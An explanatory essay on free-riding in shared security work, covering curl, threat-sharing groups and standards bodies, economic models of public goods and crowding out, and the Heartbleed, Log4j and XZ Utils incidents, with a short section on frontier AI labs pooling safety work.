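# Free-riding on shared security infrastructure as a warning for collective AI safety

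## What is shared security infrastructure, and what does free-riding on it mean?

Shared security infrastructure is the software, threat information and technical standards that many organisations rely on to keep their computer systems safe, and that none of them has to produce alone. A bank may protect its customers' connections with code that volunteers wrote, following a standard that engineers from rival companies developed together, and it may learn of a new attack from another bank that was hit first. Here, "shared pool" means any security or safety work whose results many organisations use, whoever paid for it, and "own effort" means what one organisation spends on protecting its own systems or making its own AI models safe. A bank needs both, since its staff still have to install the repaired code and act on the warning.

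### Code, warnings and standards

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may inspect, use, change and share, usually at no cost. Over 96% of codebases contain some, according to *Building a Method* (Domenech Burin, 2026). The people who review, repair and release an open-source project are called its maintainers. Many projects have only a handful of volunteers, or one person, doing this work.

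A good example is curl, a tool for transferring data over a network. Its core is a library, code that programmers build into their own products, with over twenty billion installations in cars, television sets, routers and medical devices. The project has one full-time employee, its lead developer Daniel Stenberg, and 20 to 25 active contributors in a given month, according to *The challenge of maintaining curl* (2025), a report of a talk by Stenberg. In an August 2025 blog post, *car brands running curl*, Stenberg listed 47 car brands whose vehicles contain the library and wrote that none of the companies behind them sponsored curl or bought support for it. A reply in the name of Mercedes-Benz pointed out that the company had given money in an earlier round of sponsorship, though an engineer there called the sum very small.

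Most of the money that does reach open-source projects has come from companies, which pay membership fees to foundations, sponsor developers or let staff contribute during working hours. Individuals make small donations, and governments have recently begun to pay for maintenance. According to curl's *Sponsors* page, the best help a company can give is the working time of one or two paid engineers.

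A threat-sharing group is usually an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, which serves one sector. The Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight* describes how an ISAC collects reports of attacks and weaknesses from its members, analyses them, and sends out warnings with advice on what to do. The National Council of ISACs' *Member ISACs* page lists groups for banks, carmakers, hospitals, airlines, water utilities and space companies, among others. Members generally pay for these groups. WaterISAC, for example, charges annual dues based on the type of utility and the population it serves.

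Standards bodies write the technical rules that let different companies' products work together safely. Email, encrypted connections and the system that looks up internet addresses all run on standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Anyone may read and use these standards for free. The IETF has no membership and treats everyone who takes part as a volunteer. Sponsors such as Cisco, Google and Huawei help pay for meetings, mailing lists and a secretariat, but "nobody pays for a seat", according to the IETF's *Support us* page.

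### Public goods, spillovers and free-riding

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep non-payers out. The curl library and the IETF's standards fit this definition well. A warning from an ISAC meets only the first condition. A hundred hospitals can read it as easily as one, but the ISAC can exclude a hospital that hasn't paid its dues. Such goods are called club goods. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives academic journals as another example.

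The difference matters in practice because a club can start charging its members. For more than twenty years, US federal money let state and local governments join one of these groups, the Multi-State ISAC, for free. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security cancelled that funding and the group introduced fees. Its membership fell from 18,574 on the day the money ended to 5,618 by mid-June 2026, according to *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Kizzee (2026), in *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community*, an article for the nonprofit that runs the group, celebrated passing 5,000 members under the new model. Both descriptions are fair, since the first compares the group with its subsidised past and the second with having no paying members.

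A spillover is a benefit or harm that one organisation's choice brings to others. If a router company pays an engineer to fix a flaw in curl, carmakers and hospitals that install the new version benefit too. When attackers shut down a county's emergency dispatch centre, the harm falls on people who had no say in its security budget.

Estimates of the spillovers from open source are enormous. The economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that widely used open-source software would cost $4.15 billion to recreate and is worth $8.8 trillion to its users (quoted in Willison 2025). The range for the second figure is $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. The Linux Foundation, a large open-source body, sponsored the research, and Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, judged the paper fundamentally flawed, so the estimates of the software's value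 deserve some distrust. Still, even the low end of the range is more than 600 times the cost of rebuilding, so only a very large error would overturn the conclusion that users as a group could easily afford to maintain the software.

Free-riding means using a shared pool while contributing less than one would if use depended on contributing. This is narrower than "using without paying". A village school that uses free software but would give it up rather than pay for it is not free-riding, because nobody loses a contribution that the school would otherwise have made. In the years when governments paid nothing to use the Multi-State ISAC, those that now pay its fees were free-riding by this definition, and those that later left because they could not afford the fees were not, although nobody had asked either group for money.

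So "free-riding" is a neutral description. Stenberg wrote that the car companies are "perfectly in their rights", since curl's licence doesn't require payment. Some may not know they use curl, because carmakers buy much of their software from suppliers. One reader of Stenberg's post doubted that the managers of a car brand had ever heard of the library.

### Why a firm that gains may still give nothing

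Free-riding does not require ignorance, however. Suppose fifty firms build the same library into their products. Each year, there is a 5% chance that a flaw in it will cost every firm $500,000. An outside security review costing $20,000 would reduce that chance to 3%.

The review is worth two percentage points of $500,000, or $10,000, to any one firm, so no firm will pay $20,000 for it alone. It is worth $500,000 to the fifty firms together, and if they split the bill, each would pay $400 for a gain of $10,000. But if one firm declines, the other forty-nine can still buy the review for about $408 each, and the firm that declined gets the full benefit for nothing. Declining is therefore the better choice for each firm unless its $400 decides whether the review happens at all.

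Now suppose one of the fifty firms is much larger, so that a flaw would cost it $2 million. The review is worth $40,000 to this firm, so it buys the review alone and the rest pay nothing. The economist Hal Varian proved a general version of this result in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2003). When a system's reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort, and the others free-ride.

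The large firm also stops too early. If a second review at the same price would cut the chance of a flaw from 3% to 2.5%, it would be worth $10,000 to the large firm, which would decline it, but $132,500 to all fifty firms together. In Varian's terms, a participant who decides alone adds effort until the cost of the next unit equals its benefit to that participant, whereas the group would do best to continue until that cost equals the benefit to everyone.

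In practice, many firms do contribute. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) summarises a Linux Foundation survey of 567 organisations, 72% of which contributed to open source in some form. Respondents put the benefits of contributing at 2.5 times the cost on average. One reason is that a firm that sends its changes to a library back to the project no longer has to fit them into every new release. The average organisation in the survey kept 86 privately modified versions, each taking about 60 hours of work per release.

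These figures are the respondents' own estimates, from a survey by a foundation funded partly by its corporate members, and organisations that already care about open source were probably more likely to respond. The argument about private versions is still sound for changes a firm needed anyway, but it does much less to explain why a firm would pay for a general review of code it never altered. A company can also contribute to one shared resource and free-ride on another. Toyota helped sponsor the survey, and it is on Stenberg's list of car brands that use curl.

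### Two separate failures

Shared security work can fail because there is too little of it. The invented library gets one review when its users would together benefit from a second. It can also fail because members rely on it and cut their own effort. For example, a water utility might join an ISAC, assume that the group's analysts will catch whatever matters, and stop watching its own network.

A company can protect itself well and still neglect the shared pool, as when a carmaker runs an excellent security team but gives curl nothing. Members of a threat-sharing group can also let their own defences decay while the group itself is rich and well staffed. More money helps a pool that is too small, but it does not rebuild a security team that a member has disbanded, and another member might decide that the better pool lets it do without a team as well. Whether a pool lowers or raises its members'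 own effort depends on how the efforts combine.

An organisation can cut its own effort without loss, since pools exist largely to avoid duplicate work. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. This implies that open source has already replaced about 70% of what firms would otherwise spend, which hardly anyone would call a failure. A carmaker that no longer writes its own data-transfer code probably has better code as a result. The cut becomes a failure when it leaves the organisation, or people who depend on it, less safe than they would have been without the pool, for instance because nobody at the firm checks which version of the library its products contain.

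The underfunding of shared pools is well documented. Anyone can count a project's maintainers and read its list of sponsors, and the flaws known as Heartbleed (2014) and Log4j (2021) led many people to do so. Maintainers lack time as well as money. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that AI tools have added a new strain by making flaws cheaper to find. Maintainers now receive more reports to check and flaws to fix, often on nights and weekends, while a commercial security team can budget for the same work.

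Cuts in a firm's own effort are much harder to show. A low security budget at a firm that relies on a shared pool proves little, because the budget might have been just as low without the pool, and nobody can observe what the firm would have done alone. The same problem arises in *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026), which estimates how public grants affect open-source projects, since nobody can observe how a funded project would have developed without its grant. The study therefore compares each funded project with a combination of unfunded projects that had developed similarly before the grant.

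A company's own security effort is harder to measure than work on open-source code, which leaves a public record. Companies rarely publish what they spend on security or how carefully they check the code they use. The existing measures are also ambiguous. A rise in reported flaws, for example, may mean that the software got worse or that people looked harder.

The mass departure from the Multi-State ISAC is hard to use as a test of whether free membership had been replacing local effort, because many governments left for lack of money. They may fail to raise their own effort however much they had relied on the group, and comparing them with the members that stayed would largely be comparing poorer governments with richer ones. If free membership had been replacing local effort, the governments that left should now be doing more for themselves, and there are hints of this. Cybersecurity Dive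 reported that some local officials were scrambling to fund either memberships or replacements, and that Kentucky left after reviewing its own security programmes and deciding that membership was a poor return on the money.

### Why the question now reaches AI companies

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, compete for the same customers but have begun to pool some of their safety work. In March 2025 the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, according to its *FMF Information Sharing* page. By September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning their own standards body, without government oversight (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Blomquist and colleagues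 argue that a lab bears the full cost of its safety measures while the benefits spread to everyone, so it may invest too little because it gains from what others spend. Labs could put too little into common research, and a lab could also test its own models less because others are testing theirs. The second possibility is more worrying for AI, since a shared safety method protects nobody until a lab applies it to its own model. Software already has this problem. Stenberg notes that cars often run fairly old versions of curl, and the fixes the project has published don't protect those cars until their software is updated.

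## When does a shared effort lower each member's own?

A firm has reason to cut its own security work when the shared pool makes its next hour of work worth less, and reason to do more when the pool makes that hour worth more. Economists call members' efforts strategic substitutes if an increase by one gives the others reason to do less, and strategic complements if it gives them reason to do more. The best-known theory deals with substitutes and comes from work in public economics on whether government support for a charity drives away private donors.

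### Voluntary contributions and crowding out

In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) modelled people who each divide their income between themselves and a public good, taking everyone else's gifts as given. They proved that under very weak assumptions this model has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

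Suppose four firms depend on the same open-source library. Each firm gains 12·ln(X) from the total effort X that goes into reviewing the code, where ln is the natural logarithm, minus 1 for each unit of effort it supplies. One more unit is worth 12/X to each firm, so every unit adds less than the one before. A firm keeps contributing as long as 12/X is more than 1, so the four together stop at X = 12, or 3 each if they split the work evenly. But one more unit is worth 48/X to the group, so the group would do best at X = 48. If every firm contributed 12 units instead of 3, each would have a net gain of about 34.5 instead of 26.8. A single firm that contributed 12 while the others stayed at 3 would have a net gain of only 24.5, so no firm gains by going first.

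Now a foundation donates 6 units of review. If the firms kept paying for 12, X would be 18 and the last units would be worth only 0.67 each to the firms that paid for them. So the firms cut back until X is 12 again, and their own total falls to 6. The library is no safer than before, and the foundation has in effect given the firms 6 units of cash. A fall in private contributions caused by someone else's contribution is called crowding out. If the foundation donates 20 units instead, another unit is worth only 0.6 to a firm even when no firm pays anything. The firms therefore stop contributing, and the foundation's 20 units raise the total by only 8.

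The foundation would do better to pay half of every bill. A unit then costs a firm 0.5, so the firms keep adding units until 12/X falls to 0.5, at X = 24.

| Outside support | The firms pay | The sponsor pays | Total effort X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Fixed grant of 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Fixed grant of 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Half of every bill | 12 | 12 | 24 |

A fixed grant doesn't change the price of contributing another unit, while a matching grant lowers it. According to *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), economists have proved that if everyone in the group already contributes, a small matching grant makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

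If a government raises the 6 units by taxing each of the four firms 1.5, each firm cuts its contribution by 1.5, and total funding and each firm's bank balance stay the same. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists this complete crowding out first among the surprises of the original 1986 paper. Faias and colleagues show that this happens only if all the taxpayers were already contributing and the tax takes less from each than it was giving. A tax on firms that gave nothing would bring in new money.

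In the library example even a gift from outside crowds out private effort one for one, because the amount of review a firm wants doesn't depend on how rich the firm is. People who would spend part of a windfall on the public good would cut their contributions by less than the gift. Varian also left income out when he applied the theory to computer systems, because he thought costs, benefits and the probability of failure matter much more there. That seems reasonable for companies, though it may be less so for a small town's IT department. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* drops the assumption that people know each other's incomes, and finds that crowding out can then be less than, equal to or more than one for one.

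### When a bigger pool raises own effort

In the library example, all the effort goes into the pool, but the same arithmetic can apply to a firm's work on its own systems. If a firm gains 12·ln(x + G) from its own effort x and the pool G, it chooses x = 12 − G, so each unit added to the pool reduces the firm's own effort by one unit.

The pool lowers the firm's own effort because of the plus sign in that formula, which means that the pool and the firm's staff do the same job and either can replace the other. Suppose instead that a firm gains 4·√(x(1 + G)), again at a cost of 1 per unit of x. If x is zero, the firm gains nothing, however large the pool is. This might describe warnings from a threat-sharing group, which are useless to a firm with nobody to act on them but help an analyst who reads them catch more in an hour. One more unit of the firm's own effort is worth 2·√((1 + G)/x). Setting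 this equal to the cost of 1 gives x = 4(1 + G). With no pool, the firm chooses 4. When G rises to 1, it chooses 8, and its net gain rises from 4 to 8, compared with about 7.3 if it had kept its effort at 4.

Members can respond to a pool by working harder and still underfund it. Each firm's net gain is 4(1 + G), so another unit of the pool is worth 4 to each firm. If that unit costs 10, no firm will buy it alone, although four firms would together gain 16 from it. A fixed grant is much better value here than in the library example, because it enlarges the pool and also leads every firm to add four units of its own effort.

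Most real pools probably contain some resources that replace members' own effort and some that make it more productive. For example, an automatic update that repairs a flaw replaces work that a firm's staff would have done, while a tool that helps staff search their own systems for flaws lets them accomplish more in the same time.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

So far, members' contributions have added up. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that economists had traditionally assumed this, but that other cases matter in practice. In the weakest-link case, everyone's protection equals the smallest contribution in the group, and in the best-shot case it equals the largest.

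Varian illustrated the three cases with a city's walls. If the city has one wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined labour, safety depends on total effort. If only the height of the wall's lowest point matters, safety depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best shot.

Under total effort, the work falls to the firm with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, like the large firm that bought the security review alone. Varian adds that this firm may not be the one that can do the work at the lowest cost. Suppose a bank gains 10 from a unit of effort that costs it 2, and a software company gains 3 from a unit that costs it 1. The bank has the higher ratio, so it does the work, at twice the software company's cost. The shortfall also grows with the number of firms. With forty firms in the library example instead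 of four, the total would still be 12, but the best total for the group would be 480.

The weakest-link case is different because everyone's protection depends on the least careful member. An attacker who guesses one employee's weak password can often use it to reach the rest of a company's network, however careful everyone else is. No member gains by exceeding the lowest effort in the group, so each matches it, up to the level it would choose if it set the level for everyone. Suppose each of the four firms gains 12·ln(m) from the lowest effort m. They can all settle at 12, which is also the best level for the group. Nobody can free-ride, because a firm that cuts its effort cuts its own protection by the same amount.

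They might also settle somewhere worse. If three firms are at 5, or at zero, the fourth has no reason to go higher. Varian thinks the highest of these outcomes is the most likely, since everyone prefers it, but this requires some confidence in the other members. Differences between members are a bigger problem. Suppose one of the four firms gains only 5·ln(m). It stops at 5, so the other three drop from 12 to 5, although the four together would do best at about 10. Larger groups are more likely to include a member with very high costs, so Varian concludes that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow.

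In the best-shot case only the largest effort counts. Once one firm has found and reported a flaw in a library, other firms gain nothing by searching for it. One firm does the work and the rest do none. According to Varian, this is the firm with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, as under total effort. But if two firms are about equally keen and the slightly less keen one is already doing the work, the other will probably leave it alone, because it would have to do all the work itself to get a slightly better result. Firms that can't see what the others are doing may also duplicate the work, or all wait for someone else to start.

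In the best-shot case, it is mostly good that the others stop, since their searches would have been wasted. But the firm doing the work still stops too early, as it does under total effort.

Many systems mix the three cases. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, studied "weaker-link" goods, where low contributions have a greater effect on the outcome but don't determine it alone, and "better-shot" goods, where high contributions have the greater effect. Weaker-link goods have only one equilibrium, whereas the strict weakest-link case has many.

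### What the three cases imply for policy

In the weakest-link example, help can fail to raise the group's security if it replaces the weak firm's own effort. If the other three firms give it 3 units of effort for free, it still wants a level of 5, so it cuts its own effort to 2 and the group stays at 5. If they instead pay half of its costs, its preferred level rises to 10, and the other firms raise theirs to 10 too. Each of the three is better off even after paying a third of the subsidy.

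The right fine also depends on how members' efforts combine. Under total effort, Varian shows that it is enough to fine the member that can reduce the chance of failure most cheaply, by an amount equal to the losses the failure causes everyone else. If the fine goes to the victims, they may stop making any effort, but this does no harm because the group didn't need their effort. In a weakest-link group it would be disastrous, because everyone's effort counts. Varian's solution there is a standard of due care, under which a member pays for the others' losses only if it fell short of the standard. Members can also use the standard to judge which of the many possible levels of effort to expect from one another, so even a rule that courts rarely enforce might help.

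The order in which members commit also matters. When reliability depends on total effort, a member that moves first can announce that it will do little and leave the work to the rest, so reliability is the same as or lower than when everyone decides at once. In a weakest-link group, a member can safely commit to high effort first, because the others will match it as far as their own interests allow. Public promises are therefore more useful in weakest-link groups.

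Firms also protect themselves in ways that help nobody else, for example by keeping backups. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, called this self-insurance. They added it to the three cases of shared protection, along with two new cases in which attackers go for the weakest target. In their formula, a firm's expected loss is the chance of an attack, times the damage, times the share of the damage that backups don't cover, times the chance that the group's joint protection fails.

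Because these terms multiply, shared protection and private backups are substitutes in all three classic cases. Suppose a firm's chance of being attacked times the damage is 100, and complete backups cost 50. If joint protection stops 20% of attacks, backups save 80 and the firm buys them. If it stops 80%, they save only 20 and the firm drops them, so an attack that gets through does much more damage. Conversely, a firm with complete backups loses nothing in an attack and has no reason to pay for protection. In a weakest-link group, that firm alone would reduce everyone's protection to zero. Grossklags and colleagues presented this as theory and left experiments for later.

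### What happened in the laboratory

Economists have tested parts of this theory by paying volunteers to play the games. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods*, tested all three cases. When players moved in turn, their behaviour strongly confirmed the predictions in each case. When they chose simultaneously, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal. Harrison and Hirshleifer wanted to explain why people free-ride far less than the standard theory predicts. They suggested that some everyday public goods may be closer to the weakest-link case, where theory predicts the least free-riding, than to the best-shot case, where it predicts the most.

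Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested whether a compulsory contribution cancels out voluntary ones. He had 108 economics students play in groups of three, where each could put up to seven tokens into a common fund. Given the payoffs, selfish players would settle at three tokens each, while the group would do best if each gave six. For some students, two tokens went into the fund automatically as a tax. If crowding out were complete, these students would have added one token each, keeping each student's total at three.

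The untaxed students gave 2.78 tokens on average, and the taxed students gave 3.35, including the tax. The two-token tax therefore raised contributions by only 0.57 tokens, because students offset 71.5% of it by giving less voluntarily. In the last round before each reshuffling of the groups, when students had no more rounds with their current partners, they offset 84%.

The tax explains part of the difference by ruling out choices of zero or one token, which made up about 16% of the untaxed students' choices. Raising all of those choices to two would add about 0.25 to the average, a little under half of the gap. But the taxed students also chose four or more tokens more often (38.9% of the time against 25.6%), which a minimum of two doesn't explain. Andreoni suggests that people get some pleasure from giving, and that they give more freely when a guaranteed minimum from everyone else limits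 how far others can exploit them.

Studies of real donations found much less crowding out. Andreoni cites estimates of 5%, 13% and 28%. Donors to public radio have motives, such as sympathy and social pressure, that the experiment deliberately removed. It's hard to say where companies fall between these figures. The people who approve a company's spending probably get little pleasure from giving, but a firm saves itself work by contributing its own changes to a project, and grants from others don't remove that benefit.

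### Two models of threat-sharing

In a threat-sharing group, unlike in the library example, each member chooses both how much to spend on security and how much to tell the others. Two models of such groups reach nearly opposite conclusions.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. If a firm shares what it learns, its partner gets some of the benefit of its security spending. Each firm tries to minimise its spending plus its expected loss from a breach.

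Suppose a firm that spends nothing on security is sure to suffer a breach costing $1.48 million, and that every $1,000 of spending halves the chance. A firm on its own would spend about $10,000. If two such firms share half of what they learn, every dollar one spends is worth fifty cents of security spending to the other. Each then cuts its spending to about $6,670, and its partner's spending supplies the missing $3,330 of protection. Both firms are as safe as before and spend a third less.

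Most of this cut is an efficient saving, not free-riding. The two firms together would do best if each spent about $7,060. So they would have agreed to about $2,940 of the $3,330 that each cut, and only the remaining $390 results from each ignoring the other's interests.

In this example the firms end up exactly as safe as before because own and shared effort add up dollar for dollar. Gordon and colleagues show that with other formulas, safety can rise or fall. In one, own and shared effort each reduce the risk by a proportion. If a breach costs 100 and the partner's contribution amounts to 1, a firm cuts its spending from 9 to about 6, and its chance of a breach still falls from 10% to about 7%. In another, each extra unit of own effort reduces risk by a growing proportion, and the firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 while its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%.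 The firm is still better off, because it saves more than its expected losses increase. Its customers may not be, because the firm doesn't count their losses when it decides how much to spend.

The bigger problem in this model is getting firms to share at all. In the earlier example, two firms that share spend $6,670 each. If one secretly stopped sharing, its partner would be less safe and would eventually notice and respond. Gordon and colleagues consider the case where each firm sees how much the other will share before deciding what to spend. If one firm declares that it will share nothing, its partner has to go back to spending $10,000, while the first firm needs to spend only $5,000 as long as the partner keeps sharing half. The partner gets nothing in return for sharing, so it has no reason to continue, and once both have stopped, each spends $10,000 again. Gordon and colleagues prove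 that without some further incentive, the only equilibrium is that nobody shares anything.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, model two firms that compete for the same customers. The firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. In this model, sharing and investment are strategic complements, so if one firm does more of either, the other responds by doing more of both.

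The result depends on how customers react. They trust a firm more if it invests in security and if they know a rival shares useful information with it. So when firm A shares, demand for firm B's product rises and B raises its price. A can then raise its own price without losing customers. News of A's breaches may leak out and scare customers away, but up to a point A gains more from the higher prices than it loses from the leaks. A firm that earns more from its customers also has more reason to invest in security to keep them.

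The incentive to share information grows as the two products become closer substitutes, because firms that compete fiercely gain most when price competition eases. In this model, the incentive disappears when the products don't compete at all, since a firm with no rivals gains nothing from sharing its own information and still risks leaks. The model therefore fits security companies, whose customers are likely to care about the protection they buy, better than water utilities, which rarely compete with each other.

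Gal-Or and Ghose attribute their disagreement with Gordon and colleagues mainly to these effects on demand. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out competition. They assumed that a breach costs a firm the same amount whatever happens to its partner, and that a partner's information never makes a firm's own spending more productive. They note that members would spend more if it did, but call that case unrealistic. The case seems realistic enough for warnings that need an analyst to act on them.

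The two models also define investment differently. In Gordon and colleagues' model, it is the money a firm chooses to spend. Gal-Or and Ghose explain in a footnote that their "investment" can be read as the level of security a firm reaches, which shared information lets it reach at a lower cost. Suppose a firm used to spend 10 to reach a level of 10. It then receives information worth 4 from its partner, aims for 12, and spends 8. Its investment has risen by 2 in Gal-Or and Ghose's sense but fallen by 2 in Gordon and colleagues'. A study of security budgets alone could therefore find "displacement" in a group whose members had all become safer.

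Competition does not always favour sharing. When Gal-Or and Ghose let security costs grow with sales, shared information makes each extra sale cheaper for the rival, which then cuts its prices. Firms therefore have less reason to share, and the predictions move back towards free-riding. If customers reacted badly to shared information, neither firm would share anything. Hausken (2006) models firms whose systems are connected, so that an attack on one can spread to the other. According to *A Strategic Analysis of Information Sharing Among Cyber Attackers* (Ghose and Hausken, 2006), sharing and security investment are substitutes in that model. The paper itself studies hackers who share what they know about a target, and finds that they are also tempted to take information without giving any.

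Neither Gordon and colleagues nor Gal-Or and Ghose tested their model against data, and both papers end with a call for studies of what members of real groups do. The demand effects seem weakest where customers can't see a firm's security, and most customers can't. Gordon and colleagues' assumptions are probably closer to the truth for an ordinary company in a threat-sharing group, except the one that shared information never makes a firm's own effort more valuable.

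### Conditions under which the pool displaces own effort

A pool is likely to lower its members' own effort when:

- the pool does the same job as the members' own staff, so that another hour of their work adds less once the pool exists;
- safety depends on the group's total effort or its best effort, and a careless member can't undo everyone else's work;
- members get the full benefit of the pool even if they do nothing themselves, as with a repair that installs itself;
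- outside support arrives as a fixed amount, and doesn't make each further unit of a member's effort cheaper;
- customers can't tell a careful member from a careless one, or the losses from a breach fall mainly on other people.

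## Why were OpenSSL and Log4j so poorly supported?

OpenSSL and Log4j are free software libraries that a few people maintained while companies and governments built them into a large share of the world's computer systems. A flaw in OpenSSL became public in April 2014, and one in Log4j in December 2021. Both flaws were easy for attackers to exploit and had been in publicly readable code for years.

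A popular explanation is free-riding, in which every company that used the code left somebody else to pay for checking it. Much of the record fits this explanation, but many users didn't know they depended on Log4j, and maintainers disagree about whether more money would have prevented the flaws.

### OpenSSL's income

OpenSSL encrypts traffic between computers, such as a bank's web server and a customer's laptop. Apache and Nginx, the best-known web server programs that used it, together ran over 66% of active websites in April 2014, according to *The Heartbleed Bug*, a site by the security firm Codenomicon. Many email servers, private networks and network appliances used it too.

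Steve Marquess raised money for the project through a small company, the OpenSSL Software Foundation. Soon after the flaw became public, he wrote in *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* (2014) that the foundation usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. Its developers charged $250 an hour for consulting, so a year of donations would have bought eight hours of their time.

The foundation earned most of its income from contracts. Its revenue had never exceeded $1 million in a year, and Vinyl Cache's *Raking in the dough on Free and Open Source Software* puts it at about €700,000 for the year before the disaster. Stephen Henson was the only team member without a conventional job elsewhere. When Marquess first learned what Henson earned, Marquess was one of hundreds of consultants on a US military programme and was earning more than five times as much.

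Nearly all the contracts were for something a particular customer wanted, such as a new feature, a version for unusual hardware or a government security certificate. Very few paid for general maintenance such as code review. US defence agencies had paid for certification work for a decade, but Marquess thought this work did nothing for the overall quality of the code and took scarce developers away from improving it. The theory of public goods predicts roughly this pattern, in which customers pay for their own features and leave general review to others.

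In July 2004, an OpenSSL developer was already asking users to pay for at least three months of work, mainly on new features, in a mailing-list message titled *Fundraising for OpenSSL development*.

### How Heartbleed worked and who missed it

The flaw, known as Heartbleed, was in a feature called heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was true. If an attacker sent five characters and gave the length as 64,000, the server would return the five characters followed by nearly 64,000 bytes of whatever lay next to them in its memory, which might include passwords or the secret keys that protect the whole site. The attacker could repeat this without leaving anything unusual in the server's logs. The fix added a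 check that discards any message shorter than its stated length.

Robin Seggelmann, a German researcher who had helped write the heartbeat specification, contributed the code. He said that he had "missed validating a variable containing a length", according to the Los Angeles Times' *German engineer who created 'Heartbleed' bug says it was an accident* (2014). Henson reviewed the code and also missed the error. The Register (2014) suggested that perhaps nobody else had studied the change to the library, which was 429,699 lines long.

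OpenSSL's developers added the heartbeat feature on 31 December 2011 and released it in March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found the Heartbleed flaw in it on 21 March 2014, and Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable before the flaw was announced. Netcraft, an internet research company, estimated that about 17% of encrypted web servers with certificates from trusted authorities were vulnerable. The two-thirds often given in press reports was roughly the combined market share of Apache and Nginx, and many servers running them didn't have heartbeat switched on.

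Popular websites didn't need the heartbeat feature, which its designers meant for a different version of the encryption protocol, but OpenSSL turned it on by default. Durumeric and colleagues thought a code review would probably have caught the flaw. They found no evidence in traffic recorded at four sites that anyone had exploited it before it was announced.

### Log4j and the Review Board

Log4j records what Java programs do. If someone fails to log in, for example, a program may use Log4j to write the username they typed to a file. Volunteers maintained it under the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects. According to the foundation's *Log4j Support* page, nobody paid any of the project's core developers directly to work on it, although some people contribute to Apache projects as part of their jobs. The maintainers had only three sponsors before the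 flaw became known, iTnews' *Log4j's project sponsorship skyrockets after critical bug exploitation* reports. In notes on a foundation site, team members complained that their long list of committee members made it seem that more people were active than really were.

In July 2013 a user asked the Log4j team for a new feature and supplied the code, which the team reviewed and accepted. The feature let Log4j replace certain expressions in a log entry with information from another computer, even when the expressions came from strangers. An attacker could type an expression containing the address of their own server into a login form. When the program recorded the failed login, Log4j would contact that server, and the program could load and run whatever code the attacker had put there.

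In 2016 two researchers showed at a security conference how attackers could run code through this kind of lookup. Log4j's developers did not learn that their library was exposed until 24 November 2021, when an engineer at Alibaba told them. They released a fix on 10 December, earlier than planned, because details of the flaw had leaked.

The US government had recently created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to investigate major incidents, and Log4j was its first case. In its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the Board concluded that a focused review in 2013 by someone who understood the feature's security implications could have found the flaw, but that the volunteers had no resources for one. Log4j's developers told the Board that automated security tests would have missed the flaw, but that an extensive audit might have found it.

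The Board heard from one federal department that had spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about sixteen years of full-time work. Employing one full-time reviewer from 2013 to 2021 would have taken about half as many hours. But as the Board pointed out, finding the flaw in a published version would still have forced everyone to update, so a review would have saved most of this time only if it had come before the release, or soon after it, when few organisations used the feature.

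The Board called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. It also found that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure using it. However, most victims had no duty to report an attack, so these findings may understate the harm.

### How an attacker joined XZ Utils

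The mistakes in OpenSSL and Log4j were honest ones, but XZ Utils, a data-compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux, suffered something worse, a deliberate attack. *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024) describes how the attack took several years and began with winning the trust of Lasse Collin, the one unpaid person in charge.

In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to open-source projects. An early change, to a project other than XZ Utils, replaced a function with a less secure one, and nobody noticed. The next year Tan sent a patch to the XZ Utils mailing list, and people who had never posted there began complaining that Collin worked too slowly. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reproduces a June 2022 message in which one of them expressed sympathy for Collin's mental health problems, added that "the community desires more", and suggested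 that he hand over part of the work. Eight days later Collin replied that Tan had been helping a lot and was "practically a co-maintainer already".

Tan became a co-maintainer and could then add code without anyone else's approval, according to The Intercept (2024). Tan used this position to insert a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers running the software. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March 2024, before most Linux systems had adopted the affected version.

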